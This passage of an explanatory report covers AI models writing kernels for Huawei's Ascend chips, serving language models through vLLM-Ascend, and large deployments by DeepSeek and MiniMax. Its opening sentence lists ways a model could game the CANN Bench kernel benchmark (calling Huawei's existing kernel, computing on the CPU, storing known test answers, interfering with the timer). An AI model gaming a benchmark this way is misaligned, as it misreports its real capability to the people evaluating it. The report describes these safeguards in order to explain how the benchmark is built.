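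CANN Bench also forbids models from cheating by calling Huawei's existing kernel, running the calculation on the CPU, storing the answers to known tests or interfering with the timer. It gives no points for speed unless it can attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel.

### CANNBot-CAKE

CANNBot-CAKE is Huawei's open-source system for producing complete operators that a developer can install and call from Python. It coordinates existing language models instead of training a new one. It turns a request into a precise specification and a PyTorch reference, then chooses one of four ways to generate the code. After that, it builds, installs and tests the operator, and sends any failure back to the stage that probably caused it. A second mode creates several variants of a working kernel, measures them and develops the best ones further.

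CAKE also keeps a shared collection of lessons from earlier runs, such as compiler errors and their fixes. People review the lessons before the system treats them as reliable. Pan and colleagues did not measure how much the collection improves the results.

They report results for CANN Bench's 53 operators on the Ascend 950PR:

| Measure | Public cases | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases passed | 1,060 of 1,060 | 4,167 of 4,240 |
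| Operators that passed every case | 53 of 53 | 38 of 53 |
| Average score out of 100 | 79.31 | 77.95 |
| Average score for the hardest operators | 74.11 | 63.34 |

These figures use the best leaderboard result for each operator, so a developer who runs CAKE once should expect somewhat worse results. CAKE did very well on correctness but only moderately well on speed. Its kernels were on average 1.33 times as fast as the baseline. If the leaderboard uses the formula above, a kernel that is always correct and scores 79.31 has closed about 30% of the gap between the existing implementation and the hardware limit.

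Optimizing a single kernel can take a lot of work. For EngramGateFusion, a recent operator for which Huawei had no optimized kernel, CAKE made 1,037 model calls over 20 rounds and reduced the total time for 20 test cases from 1,452 to 776 microseconds. The final kernel was on average 29.5 times as fast as plain PyTorch, which used about 100 small operators, but still took 12.6 times as long as the theoretical minimum. That minimum is optimistic and may be impossible to reach in practice.

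The first official submission of this kernel also failed 12 of the 20 cases. CAKE had developed the kernel on a chip with 48 vector cores, where it seemed correct. The grading chip had 40, and on that chip the CPU program and the kernel divided the buffer differently. CAKE later fixed the problem.

### Recent models and existing kernels

*AscendGYM* tested models from 2026 on the Ascend 910C in November. The models had to speed up 17 working kernels rather than write new ones. The kernels came from CANN and from vLLM-Ascend, Huawei's adapter for a program that serves language models. The existing kernels are a stronger baseline than plain PyTorch.

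Two combinations of model and coding tool sped up the code for all 17 tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code made seven of them more than twice as fast. GPT-5.6 in Codex did so for three, with an average speed-up of 1.69 times. GPT-5.6 also produced correct code for every task in Claude Code, but its average speed-up there was only 1.05 times, so the coding tool can make a large difference.

About 70% of the combinations averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2 times, and the best speed-up for a kernel that assigns tokens to experts was 1.17 times. Some combinations produced no correct version for several tasks.

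The 17 kernels came from the easiest of three groups, and the harder groups include sparse attention. Opus 5 in Claude Code used about 82 million tokens per kernel, and GPT-5.6 in Codex used about 140 million. A company might accept using that many tokens for a kernel that runs millions of times a day, but not for one it rarely uses.

These results show that leading models can now edit Ascend C without breaking it, at least in fairly simple kernels. They can't replace the 2.1% figure from 2025, because each model started from working code.

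### Liang Wenfeng's view of CUDA's advantage

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly believes that AI coding and TileLang are dismantling CUDA's advantage. The results above partly support this view. A company that lacks an element-by-element or normalization kernel can now often get a working version without hiring an Ascend C specialist. TileLang should make this even easier, because the model has less code to write and fewer details to get wrong.

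AI models also write CUDA kernels, and they have seen far more examples of those than of Ascend kernels. But a company that wants to leave Nvidia mainly cares about the cost of replacing its existing code, and AI can lower that cost even if CUDA remains easier to program.

Kernels are also only one part of CUDA's advantage. AscendGYM uses one chip for each evaluation, and the other tests also score kernels individually. Their results don't show whether an AI model can write code that lets hundreds of chips exchange data quickly and recover when one fails, which large mixture-of-experts models depend on.

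In the earlier break-even formula, AI-written kernels mainly reduce F, the one-off cost of porting. They could also reduce m, the yearly cost of maintenance, if a model can repair a kernel whenever CANN changes. That is still an open question, because these studies mostly measure new kernels. Old advice can also stop working, so CAKE labels its lessons by hardware and CANN version. Someone at the company still has to notice when a kernel breaks and check the repair.

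Rare faults are harder to find than slow code. Even among the best CAKE results, 15 of 53 operators failed at least one hidden case. A kernel with a missing synchronization flag can still give the correct result in a single run. CANN Bench can repeat a test with fresh inputs, but it doesn't do this by default for its leaderboard.

A kernel that gives a wrong answer for one input in 1,000 has a roughly 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 tests with random inputs. If it runs a million times a day on similar inputs, it will produce about 1,000 wrong results daily. Tests that include awkward sizes and extreme values should catch more faults, but only of the kinds their designers thought of.

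## Serving language models with vLLM on Ascend, and what breaks

To run a language model for many users, a company needs correct kernels and a serving program, which accepts requests, keeps the chips busy and divides the model among them. vLLM, an open-source serving program, runs on Ascend through a plug-in called vLLM-Ascend. In a July 2026 field study, Yu had to change the plug-in's code in twelve places before using it to serve two large models on Ascend chips.

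### What a serving program does

Serving programs process requests in batches so that a chip can use many of the parameters it reads for several users at once. Because answers vary in length, vLLM updates the batch after every step, letting a waiting request replace a finished one. This is called continuous batching.

The program also stores attention data about earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to recalculate it for each new one. This store, called the KV cache (short for keys and values), grows with every token, and the length of an answer isn't known in advance. If the program reserved space for 8,000 tokens per request but the average request used 1,000, seven eighths of the space would stay empty. vLLM instead assigns memory in small blocks as a request grows, a method called paged attention. With blocks of 128 tokens, each request leaves space for at most 127 tokens unused.

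Large models need several chips, and a serving program can combine four ways of using them:

- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices in each layer among the chips, which then have to combine their results.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the layers, and each group passes its results to the next.
- Data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on each group of chips and sends them different requests.
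- Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over the chips.

In May 2025 vLLM introduced a plug-in system that lets chip makers add support for their hardware without changing vLLM's main code. vLLM's developers had worked on this with Huawei's Ascend team since December 2024. Each plug-in contains the chip maker's code for controlling the chips, running the model, calculating attention and moving data between chips. Users install vLLM and the plug-in, and vLLM finds the plug-in when it starts.

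vLLM-Ascend is still closely tied to vLLM. It replaces some of vLLM's functions at startup because the two projects release at different times and Ascend has different hardware limits. The vLLM-Ascend project calls these patches a temporary solution and would rather contribute the changes to vLLM itself. For now, users have to install matching versions of both.

### Recording and replaying kernels

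Generating one token takes nearly a thousand operators, according to a December 2025 version of vLLM Ascend's *ACL Graph*. In eager mode, the CPU launches them one at a time. If each launch takes 10 microseconds and the chip finishes each operator in 4, a thousand operators take about 10 milliseconds, and the chip is idle 60% of that time.

Graph capture removes most of this delay. The software records the sequence of kernels once, and the CPU can then start the whole sequence with a single launch. In the example, a token would take little more than 4 milliseconds.

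Each recording works only for one batch size, so vLLM makes many. By default it records sizes 1, 2 and 4, then multiples of 8 up to 248, and multiples of 16 from 256 upwards. If a batch has size 19, vLLM pads it to 24 and uses the recording for that size. Batches above the largest recorded size run in eager mode, where launch delays matter less because each operator has more work to do.

Nvidia's version of this technique is called CUDA Graph, and Ascend's is ACL Graph. On Ascend, the CPU also has to write new settings for some attention kernels into the recording before each replay, because the KV cache grows with each token. If the update comes too early or too late, the chip may use the settings for the wrong token. According to the current version of vLLM Ascend's *ACL Graph* document, this can cause wrong results or make the program hang. The plug-in therefore makes each replay wait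 for its update.

The choice of kernel can also change. In CANN 8.3, one attention operator could switch to a different kernel for long sequences, according to xLLM's *graph mode design*. A recording always replays the same kernel, so developers have to prevent such switches before making the recording.

Ascend also used to have room for relatively few recordings. Each one needs at least one stream, a queue through which the CPU sends work to the chip. Of the 2,048 streams, the plug-in reserved 248, leaving 1,800. This was a problem in piecewise mode, which runs attention eagerly and separately records each part of the model between attention steps. A model with 60 layers needs 61 recordings for each batch size, so 1,800 streams were enough for at most 29 sizes. vLLM's standard list has 51 sizes up to 512, which would take 3,111 recordings.

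By June 2026, newer versions of CANN and the driver had raised the limit to about 32,000 recordings on the A3 (Huawei's name for the 910C generation) and 64,000 on the Ascend 950, according to vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026). If capture still runs out of resources, vLLM Ascend's *Graph Mode Guide* recommends recording fewer sizes, upgrading CANN or temporarily returning to eager mode.

The guide also lists a restriction for the types of attention that DeepSeek's models use. The plug-in can record the whole model only when all requests in a batch are at the same stage. A batch that mixes new prompts with half-finished answers has to use piecewise or eager mode.

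### Yu's two models

vLLM Ascend advertises that popular open models, including mixture-of-experts and multimodal ones, "can run seamlessly" on Ascend. Yu tested two of the more demanding cases on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips and version 0.13 of the plug-in. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4.

In the first, V4-Flash graded the answers of twenty other language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to questions about values and safety. There were tens of thousands of prompts for each model, so steady throughput mattered more than quick replies. The second combined V4-Flash with the image-reading part of Qwen3.5 to answer questions about images.

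| | Judge | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 300 GB | about 540 GB |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Use of the 16 chips | Two copies on eight chips each | One copy in two pipeline stages of eight chips |
| Graph capture | For decode only | Off |
| Largest batch | 128 requests | 8 requests |

V4-Flash's attention allows tensor parallelism across at most eight chips. The judge needs about 300 / 8 = 37.5 GB per chip, which fits in each chip's 64 GB. The image model would need 540 / 8 = 67.5 GB, so Yu had to split its layers into two pipeline stages. Each chip then held 34 GB of the language model and 2 GB of the image part. vLLM could use about 59 GB per chip, which left 23 GB for the KV cache and intermediate results.

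This second stage caused much of the trouble. The plug-in's developers had set up the text version of V4-Flash with a single stage, so nobody had properly tested the code for passing data between stages.

### Patches and disabled features

Yu wrote a script that applied the twelve patches each time the server started. Most of them changed the file that runs the model or the one that defines V4. They fixed unrelated faults, including these:

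- Some chips looked for an attention weight in layers they did not hold, and the program crashed.
- The plug-in set up memory for sparse attention only if the model was text-only. The image model started normally but crashed on its first real prompt.
- Both pipeline stages tried to insert the image data into the prompt, which only the first should do.
- The program sized a buffer between the stages for decode, when each request adds only a token or so. The buffer was too small for a whole prompt.

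Yu also switched off several features meant to make the models faster. One was sequence parallelism, which divides the tokens among the chips for part of the calculation. With eight chips and a prompt of 4,096 tokens, each chip would hold data for 512. But the plug-in inserted image data for all 4,096, so the sizes didn't match. Another was a fused kernel that sends tokens to experts. It needed the token numbers, which were missing during the memory test at startup.

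Speculative decoding was less reliable on Ascend than on CUDA. It uses a small extra part of the model to guess one or more upcoming tokens, which the main model then checks together, saving time when the guesses are right. Yu set it up for the judge with one guessed token, but concluded that it was safest to leave it off.

### A fault that produced no error message

One fault affected how V4-Flash passes data between pipeline stages. For each token, the model carries several parallel streams of intermediate values from layer to layer, and it should combine them only at the end. The plug-in instead combined them at the end of each stage, then gave the next stage identical copies of the result.

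Suppose there are four streams with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, and combining them means averaging them. The second stage should receive 1, 3, 5 and 7, but it receives 4, 4, 4 and 4. If its first layer subtracts the last stream from the first, the result is 0 instead of −6, and all later layers then work with wrong numbers.

The program kept running because the second stage received the right amount of data in the right format. The startup checks couldn't reveal the fault because they mainly measure memory use and prepare the software, and do not compare the model's answers with correct ones. The fault never appeared with a single stage, since the first stage was also the last.

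Yu fixed it by sending all the streams to the second stage and combining them only after the last layer. With four streams, this sends four times as much data between the stages, but the model needs that data. Yu recommends comparing the faulty version with a correct one layer by layer. In this case, the two would match up to the end of the first stage and then diverge, which would place the fault at the handover.

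After the repairs, the image model answered 57.8% of 900 questions correctly on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, and 48.0% of 1,730 on the harder MMMU-Pro. These scores matched or exceeded those of the same model in its original framework, so the port had no large fault on this type of question. A fault that spoiled one answer in a hundred could have gone unnoticed. The test also required very short answers, so it was a poor check for errors that build up over a long text. Yu published no comparable scores for the judge.

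### Crashes and a low throughput peak

Even after the patches, the server sometimes crashed under sustained load. The chips reported error 507015 or 507035 and a message that a transfer engine had used a memory address outside the permitted range. Yu could not trace the error to a particular operator but suspected rare faults in CANN's kernels. A wrong index from the plug-in could presumably cause the same message.

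Yu used a separate program that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. A restart took several minutes because the software had to compile operators and prepare the model again. During such delays, the log contained only a message that some process might be hanging or busy, so an administrator could not tell whether to wait or restart the server.

The judge's throughput peaked when about four streams of requests ran at once. With six streams, dozens of requests queued, more requests failed, and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. If Yu measured this slowdown from the four-stream peak, total throughput fell to about 30% of the maximum (6 × 0.2 / 4).

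Each stream must have sent many requests at once, because six streams sending one at a time could not have left dozens waiting. The result therefore doesn't mean that 16 chips could serve only four people. Yu blames the operator library and the scheduler, which decides when to run each request, but did not run the same test on Nvidia GPUs. Long prompts or a full KV cache might produce a similar pattern.

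Yu acknowledges most of the study's limits. It covers one machine, one release line of the plug-in and two models chosen from the hardest cases. The speed measurements are rough observations from daily operation. Yu worked alone and does not report how many hours the patches took, so other companies cannot use the study to estimate the work involved. It is most useful as a detailed record of what can fail, often when features that may work individually are combined.

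The software was also several months old when the study appeared. Version 0.13 came out in February 2026, and vLLM Ascend still marked its support for some DeepSeek models as experimental. By July the project had published test versions up to 0.22.

### What later versions fixed

The plug-in's developers worked on most of the areas that had caused Yu trouble.

| Problem in Yu's study | Later changes |
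|---|---|
| V4 support was incomplete | June: support for the whole model, first on older chips and then on the Ascend 950 |
| V4 failed with several pipeline stages | June: fixes for several such faults |
| Sequence parallelism failed with images | April: support for some image models with DeepSeek-style attention |
| Speculative decoding was unreliable | June and July: V4 support, including graph capture |
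| Few recordings for graph capture | June: much higher limits |
| Fused kernel for sending tokens to experts failed | April: advice against using it in some setups with several copies of a model |

It is unclear from the vLLM Ascend notes whether the pipeline fixes included the one for V4's parallel streams, so anyone repeating Yu's setup should still compare its results with those from a correct version.

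DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, but full support for it first appeared in a test version on 3 June and reached a final version on 16 August. A company that uses only final versions would have waited about four months. Some V4 code existed before the test version, as Yu's patches changed it.

New faults also appeared as the plug-in gained features. Many occurred when companies ran prefill and decode on separate chips, which requires copying the KV cache from one group of chips to the other. In April, Qwen3 models gave inaccurate answers in this setup. In late June, the setup still produced errors when combined with speculative decoding, possibly because old data remained in the cache. In July, a large Qwen3.5 model on the Ascend 950 could alternate between correct and incorrect answers, even without speculative decoding.

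Several other problems on the July list would affect a live service:

- DeepSeek V4-Pro could use more and more memory on the 910C generation and the Ascend 950 until it ran out or became unstable.
- The program that distributes requests could hide a decode error and return an empty answer marked as successful.
- Some V4-Flash setups could start an extra process on the wrong chip during a second round of testing.
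- The plug-in could not combine pipeline stages with a method that divides long prompts among chips.

A check like Yu's, which restarts a server when it stops responding, might miss an empty answer marked as successful and would miss a wrong one. Operators also have to send test questions with known answers and check the replies.

Several of these faults involve recent, widely used models in setups that large companies need, though later versions may have fixed some of them. A long list of known faults doesn't prove that Ascend is less reliable than Nvidia, because developers who test more find more faults, and vLLM on Nvidia GPUs has them too.

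### The cost of keeping up

Between 6 February and 10 November 2026, the project published 20 versions of the plug-in, according to vLLM Ascend's *Versioning Policy*. Four were final versions, 15 were release candidates for testing, and one fixed errors in a final version. Each final version needed a different combination of Huawei's software:

| Plug-in | Date | CANN | torch_npu | Triton-Ascend |
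|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13.0 | 6 February | 8.5.0 | 2.8.0.post2 | 3.2.0 |
| 0.18.0 | 30 April | 8.5.1 | 2.9.0.post1 | 3.2.0, development version |
| 0.23.0 | 16 August | 9.1.0 | 2.10.0.post4 | 3.2.2 |
| 0.30.0 | 29 October | 9.2.1 | 2.10.0.post7 | 3.6.0.post2 |

An upgrade can therefore change the kernels, the PyTorch adapter and the serving program at once. If the model then gives different answers, the team has to find out which change caused the difference.

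Settings change as well. Yu turned off sequence parallelism with an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to the program. In June the plug-in's developers moved this setting to a configuration option with a different name. A team that upgrades from 0.13 has to update its startup script, or the old setting may have no effect. In July the developers split one option for sparse attention into two and announced plans to remove about a dozen features.

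Newer versions aren't always faster. In July, users reported that one DeepSeek-V3.1 model produced about 15% fewer tokens per second on a newer version than on version 0.18 in some large installations.

Suppose a team has twelve patches of its own, as Yu does. If each patch takes a day to check or rewrite and testing the whole service takes eight more, each upgrade takes 20 working days. Installing all four final versions would take 80 days, and installing all 20 versions would take 400. If the plug-in's developers accepted six of the patches, an upgrade would take 14 days and the four final versions 56. These figures are invented, but they show why Yu recommends contributing fixes to the project. Upgrade work is part of m, the yearly maintenance cost in the earlier break-even formula.

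Companies with Nvidia GPUs also have to upgrade and retest vLLM. The extra work on Ascend comes from the plug-in, its matching versions of CANN and torch_npu, and any private patches.

A team can avoid some of this work by staying on an older version. In November the project still listed the 0.13 branch as maintained, meaning it receives fixes, but developers normally add a fix to the newest code first and copy it to older branches later. A company that buys Ascend 950 chips to run V4 also needs a version from June or later, so it cannot keep a setup that worked in February.

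## Live services running on Ascend

Yu, working alone, struggled to keep language models running on one machine with 16 Ascend chips. By December 2026, DeepSeek was serving substantial public traffic on Ascend 950 chips, and half of its answers began within 0.28 seconds. DeepSeek had newer chips and software and, unlike Yu, wrote its own serving program, had Huawei's support and could design its models with Ascend in mind.

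### How to measure a service

Four figures describe how well a service runs:

- **Time to first token** is how long a user waits between sending a prompt and seeing the answer begin. It depends mostly on prefill and on any queue.
- **Tokens per second per user** is how fast the rest of the answer appears. Engineers often give the time per token instead, so 50 milliseconds per token means 20 tokens per second.
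- **Tokens per second per chip** is the output for all users together, divided by the number of chips. It largely determines the cost.
- **The cache hit rate** is the share of input tokens for which the service can reuse attention data from an earlier request.

Processing more conversations in each batch increases a chip's total output but slows the response to each user. In a hypothetical example, each decode step takes 8 milliseconds to read the model's parameters, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each conversation in the batch.

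| Conversations at once | Time per step | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 ms | 111 | 1,111 |
| 50 | 13 ms | 77 | 3,846 |
| 200 | 28 ms | 36 | 7,143 |

The chip produces more than six times as much output with 200 simultaneous conversations as with 10, but each user gets a third of the speed. A company can therefore advertise either a fast service or a cheap one using the same hardware.

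Services can also differ in time to first token, and the one that starts answering sooner may take longer to finish a long answer. Suppose service A runs 10 conversations per chip and takes 5 seconds to start answering a long prompt, while service B runs 200 but starts after 0.25 seconds because it has cached most of the prompt. B finishes a 100-token answer in about 3 seconds, compared with about 6 for A, but a 1,000-token answer takes B 28 seconds and A 14.

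SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on B300* gives a real example of the trade-off. An Nvidia B300 serving M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, generates 11,209 tokens per second when each user receives 50 per second, enough for about 224 users per chip. The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Other lengths or speeds per user would change the result, so SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists these conditions above its figures.

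### CloudMatrix384 in June 2025

The main earlier demonstration of a large model on Ascend used Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which connects 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 Huawei CPUs through a network that lets any chip exchange data directly with any other. Zuo and colleagues, from Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, served DeepSeek-R1 on it.

The system divides the work among three pools of hardware, for prefill, decode and caching. Every chip can read the cached data at the same speed, no matter which chip calculated it. A new request can therefore go to any free chip, not just one near its data, which makes scheduling much simpler. The operator can also enlarge one pool without the others, for example when users start sending longer prompts.

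For decode, the team spread R1's experts over as many as 320 dies, or 160 chips, with one expert on each die. R1 chooses among 256 experts in each layer, so the other 64 dies presumably hold extra copies of those experts and the expert that every token uses. No die has to run several experts one after another, but tokens travel between many more chips, which adds delay. The team hid part of this delay by splitting each batch in two and sending one half over the network while the chips processed the other.

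They also converted the model to 8-bit integers, since the 910C cannot calculate in R1's original FP8 format. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model was about as accurate as DeepSeek's official service.

| Stage | Limit on time per token | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, prompts of about 4,000 tokens | – | 6,688 |
| Decode | 50 ms | 1,943 |
| Decode | 15 ms | 538 |

The number of conversations a chip can handle at once is its output multiplied by the time per token. This is at most 97 under the looser limit (1,943 × 0.05) and 8 under the stricter one (538 × 0.015). The stricter limit requires answers to be at least 3.3 times as fast as the looser one does, and meeting it reduced output per chip by 72%.

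Zuo and colleagues concluded that their system was more efficient than Nvidia's H100 and H800, based on published results for those chips. They measured efficiency as tokens per second divided by a chip's peak arithmetic speed. Decode depends heavily on memory speed, so a chip with less arithmetic power can score better on this measure without serving more users or costing less. The results do show that a team with Huawei's engineers could run a 671-billion-parameter model well on the 910C, even though other developers were still complaining about CANN.

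### DeepSeek V4 at its launch

Huawei's engineers had to adapt R1 to their chips after DeepSeek finished the model. DeepSeek considered Ascend while it was developing V4, which SemiAnalysis described in June 2026 as co-designed in part for inference on Huawei's chips.

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion, according to Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. SemiAnalysis lists the same figure for V4-Pro, and an 8-bit version of V4-Flash takes up about 280 GB, which is consistent with 284 billion parameters at one byte each. The models accept up to a million tokens, compared with 128,000 for their predecessor.

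V4 ran on the Ascend 950 and the older A3 systems from the first day. Huawei had prepared its own inference code for the 950DT, and SemiAnalysis examined that code in detail. The code runs several streams of work at once, so the chips can calculate while data moves between them.

DeepSeek had also tested dividing the experts' work more finely on Ascend, according to BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Unleashed*. In general, this technique splits the tokens for the experts into small groups, so a chip can start on the first group while later ones are still arriving instead of waiting for all the tokens.

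Despite this early support, DeepSeek probably ran most of its own users' traffic on Nvidia chips in April and then moved a growing part to Ascend. BestHub reported that the V4 release still ran on CUDA, with Ascend 950 systems to follow in the second half of the year. BestHub is a weak source and gives the wrong year for those systems, but DeepSeek itself linked lower V4-Pro prices to their arrival. Tom's Hardware, however, reported that DeepSeek used the 950PR for inference.

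Even in October, Shan and Patel did not expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software until 2028, or possibly 2027. One reason they gave for the shift was pressure to build an all-Chinese supply chain, so their forecast is only partly a judgement about the software.

Cloud customers also had to wait for the new chips. Huawei Cloud began selling its Ascend 950 cluster service in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei said better scheduling, caching and algorithms raised token throughput by 20% over its previous generation of infrastructure.

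### DeepInfer and its two-hour snapshot

DeepSeek runs its own services on DeepInfer, a serving program that fills the same role as vLLM. DeepSeek first published it on 20 October 2026, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December, DeepSeek added the production code that serves V4.1 Flash, a later version of the smaller model, on Ascend.

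The new code covers more than the kernel libraries DeepSeek had released in September. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) lists optimized kernels, communication between chips, memory management and task scheduling. Asynchronous scheduling lets the CPU prepare the next batch while the chips process the current one. Another component makes the model answer in a fixed format, such as JSON, that other programs can read reliably.

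DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a company could use the same serving program on both Blackwell and Ascend, although the kernels and communication code underneath would still differ. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets companies change the code and use it commercially.

DeepSeek published figures from two hours of live operation on the Ascend 950:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average input | about 98,000 tokens per request |
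| Median time to first token | 277 ms |
| Speed per stream | about 138 tokens per second |
| Income at off-peak prices | 118 yuan per card per hour |

At these speeds, a 500-token answer would take about 3.9 seconds, which is fast for such long inputs. The wait before the first token is short largely because of caching. TechNode says most input tokens benefited from it but doesn't give the exact share.

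Inputs this long often come from coding agents and similar programs, which resend the whole conversation with each request and add only a little at the end. The service can store the attention data for the old part and calculate only the new part. It can reuse the stored data only up to the first changed token, because each token's data depends on all the tokens before it. If an agent changes a date at the top of its prompt, the service may therefore have to recalculate everything after it.

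The next table shows how fast the system would have to process new input to start answering a 98,000-token request in 277 milliseconds, ignoring queues and the time to load cached data.

| Share of input in the cache | New tokens to process | Speed needed for this one request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 354,000 tokens per second |
| 90% | 9,800 | 35,400 |
| 95% | 4,900 | 17,700 |
| 99% | 980 | 3,500 |

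This one request would need the full prefill speed of about 53 chips in the CloudMatrix384 test without a cache, or about half a chip with 99% of the input cached. The comparison is rough because V4.1 Flash and the Ascend 950 differ from R1 and the 910C. Still, a customer who sends a new 98,000-token document should expect to wait much longer than 277 milliseconds.

The table also gives the average input length but the median wait. If a few very long requests raised the average, the typical request was shorter than 98,000 tokens. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest requests took, and users tend to notice those most.

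Caching helps less with the 138 tokens per second because the chips still have to generate every output token, though it does free chips that would otherwise be busy with prefill. That speed is therefore better evidence that the Ascend decode code runs well than the 277 milliseconds is.

The speed per stream does not show how many users shared each chip, but the income figure from TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives a rough idea of each chip's output. That figure, 118 yuan, is about $17 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. In October, DeepSeek put its income at $38 per GPU per hour, also at off-peak prices, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). If the October figure refers to Nvidia GPUs serving a similar model at the same prices, an Ascend card did a little under half as much paid work as a GPU.

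That ratio would be plausible for a 950DT, which has half the memory bandwidth of a B300 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, costs about half as much. But DeepSeek may have measured the two figures under quite different loads, and the reports don't identify the exact Ascend model.

The income also helps explain why DeepSeek would accept high porting costs. If a card earned 118 yuan an hour for only a tenth of the year, it would bring in about 103,000 yuan, more than the reported price of a 950PR. Part of that would go to servers, electricity and staff.

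ServerNews reported that one DeepSeek cluster processed 155 trillion tokens a day. If that total includes cached input, it overstates the computing done, because the cluster looked up much of the data instead of recalculating it.

### MiniMax M4 on the 950DT

MiniMax released its M4 model on 3 December 2026. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. In its announcement, MiniMax (2026) claims that, at 100 tokens per second per user, M4 on Huawei's 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. It adds that the 950DT has half the GB300's high-bandwidth memory and 13% of its computing power.

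The comparison uses two different models as well as two different chips:

| | Ascend result | Nvidia result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | MiniMax M4 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 |
| Chip | 950DT | GB300 |
| Speed per user | 100 tokens per second | 100 tokens per second |
| Throughput per chip | 1,589 tokens per second | about 530, from MiniMax's ratio |
| Source of the measurement | MiniMax | SemiAnalysis |

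The 1,589 figure comes from MiniMax's technical report, which *MiniMax M4 출시* (박, 2026) summarizes for Korean developers. The figure means each chip serves about 16 users at this speed.

The two sides probably also received different amounts of tuning. SemiAnalysis tries to test chips with publicly available software and settings, so that its results reflect what other users could achieve. MiniMax tuned its own model for a chip it had worked on closely with Huawei.

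박 notes that above about 130 tokens per second per user, M4 on the 950DT falls below DeepSeek's V4-Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on the GB300. So a customer who wants very fast answers might prefer the Nvidia system, even going by MiniMax's own chart.

Downing (2026), in *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, puts the claim more cautiously, as equal speed rather than a threefold lead. The headline could suggest that both chips ran M4, but they did not. A fair test would run M4 on both, with similar effort spent on each. Outsiders can't do this until MiniMax releases the model's parameters, and it has given no date for that.

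### How M4 gets by with less memory

Much of M4's advantage comes from a new attention design. The model has 68 layers, and each layer stores a single list of 256 numbers per token. At one byte per number, that is 17,408 bytes per token (68 × 256), a quarter of what MiniMax's earlier method needed. A million-token conversation takes up about 17 GB.

Sixteen such conversations would need about 279 GB, almost twice the 144 GB of memory on a 950DT, not counting the model itself. MiniMax therefore keeps most of this data on solid-state drives (SSDs), which hold much more than the chip's memory but are much slower. Only recent tokens, frequently used blocks and a compact index stay in the chip's memory.

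Like DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, M4 uses sparse attention. For each new token, every layer scores blocks of 16 earlier tokens and picks the best 128 blocks, which hold 2,048 tokens. That is about 0.2% of a million-token conversation. Chosen blocks that are not already in fast memory come from the SSDs.

M4 selects the blocks two layers before it needs them, so the SSDs can deliver them while the chip computes the layers in between. At 100 tokens per second, generated one at a time, each layer takes about 0.15 milliseconds, which gives the SSDs roughly 0.3 milliseconds. If a block arrives late, it delays the attention computation.

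The fast memory still has to hold most of the blocks the model uses, because reading them all from SSDs would be a heavy load. The 68 layers read about 36 MB per token (68 × 2,048 × 256 bytes), which at 1,589 tokens per second is 57 GB per second for each chip.

MiniMax reports that the new attention made prefill 4.48 times and decode 8 times as fast as before. 박 explains that these figures cover only the attention kernel, not the step that selects the blocks, so the whole model sped up less. The same design should also save memory on a GB300, which is another reason not to read the threefold lead as a comparison of chips.

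### What the expert teams' results mean for other developers

These services show that Ascend can run models with hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters at useful speeds. DeepSeek's live traffic is stronger evidence of this than a benchmark. When a smaller team gets poor results on the same chips, the cause may well be its kernels, its serving software or a poor match between model and chip.

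The results are much less informative about the effort required, because they describe finished systems. MiniMax, like DeepSeek, had Huawei's help. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that a Huawei inference expert described the cooperation at a MiniMax event in December.

At the same event, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, which he credited to a redesign of the whole system, from the model to the hardware. A developer running an existing model can't get most of that gain, because changing the model's attention mechanism to suit Ascend would require retraining it.

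MiniMax made these changes because of shortages, not because Ascend had become easy to use. It explained that memory for AI chips was relatively scarce in China, and Yan named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on M4. MiniMax also designed the model to run on several makes of chip, including Alibaba's Zhenwu M890. The company seems to be making the most of whatever chips it can get rather than choosing Ascend over Nvidia.

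DeepSeek said it released the Ascend code to help more teams deploy models on Chinese chips (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). A company whose model uses a different attention method could reuse the scheduling but might have to write its own kernels.

The easiest public route is vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, which explains how to run an 8-bit version of that model on a single server with eight Ascend cards, using a ready-made software image and a startup script. Prefill and decode share the same cards, whereas Huawei used separate pools for them in CloudMatrix384. V4-Pro would not fit in 8-bit form, because its 1.6 trillion parameters need about 1,600 GB of memory and the larger of the two servers in the guide has 1,024 GB.

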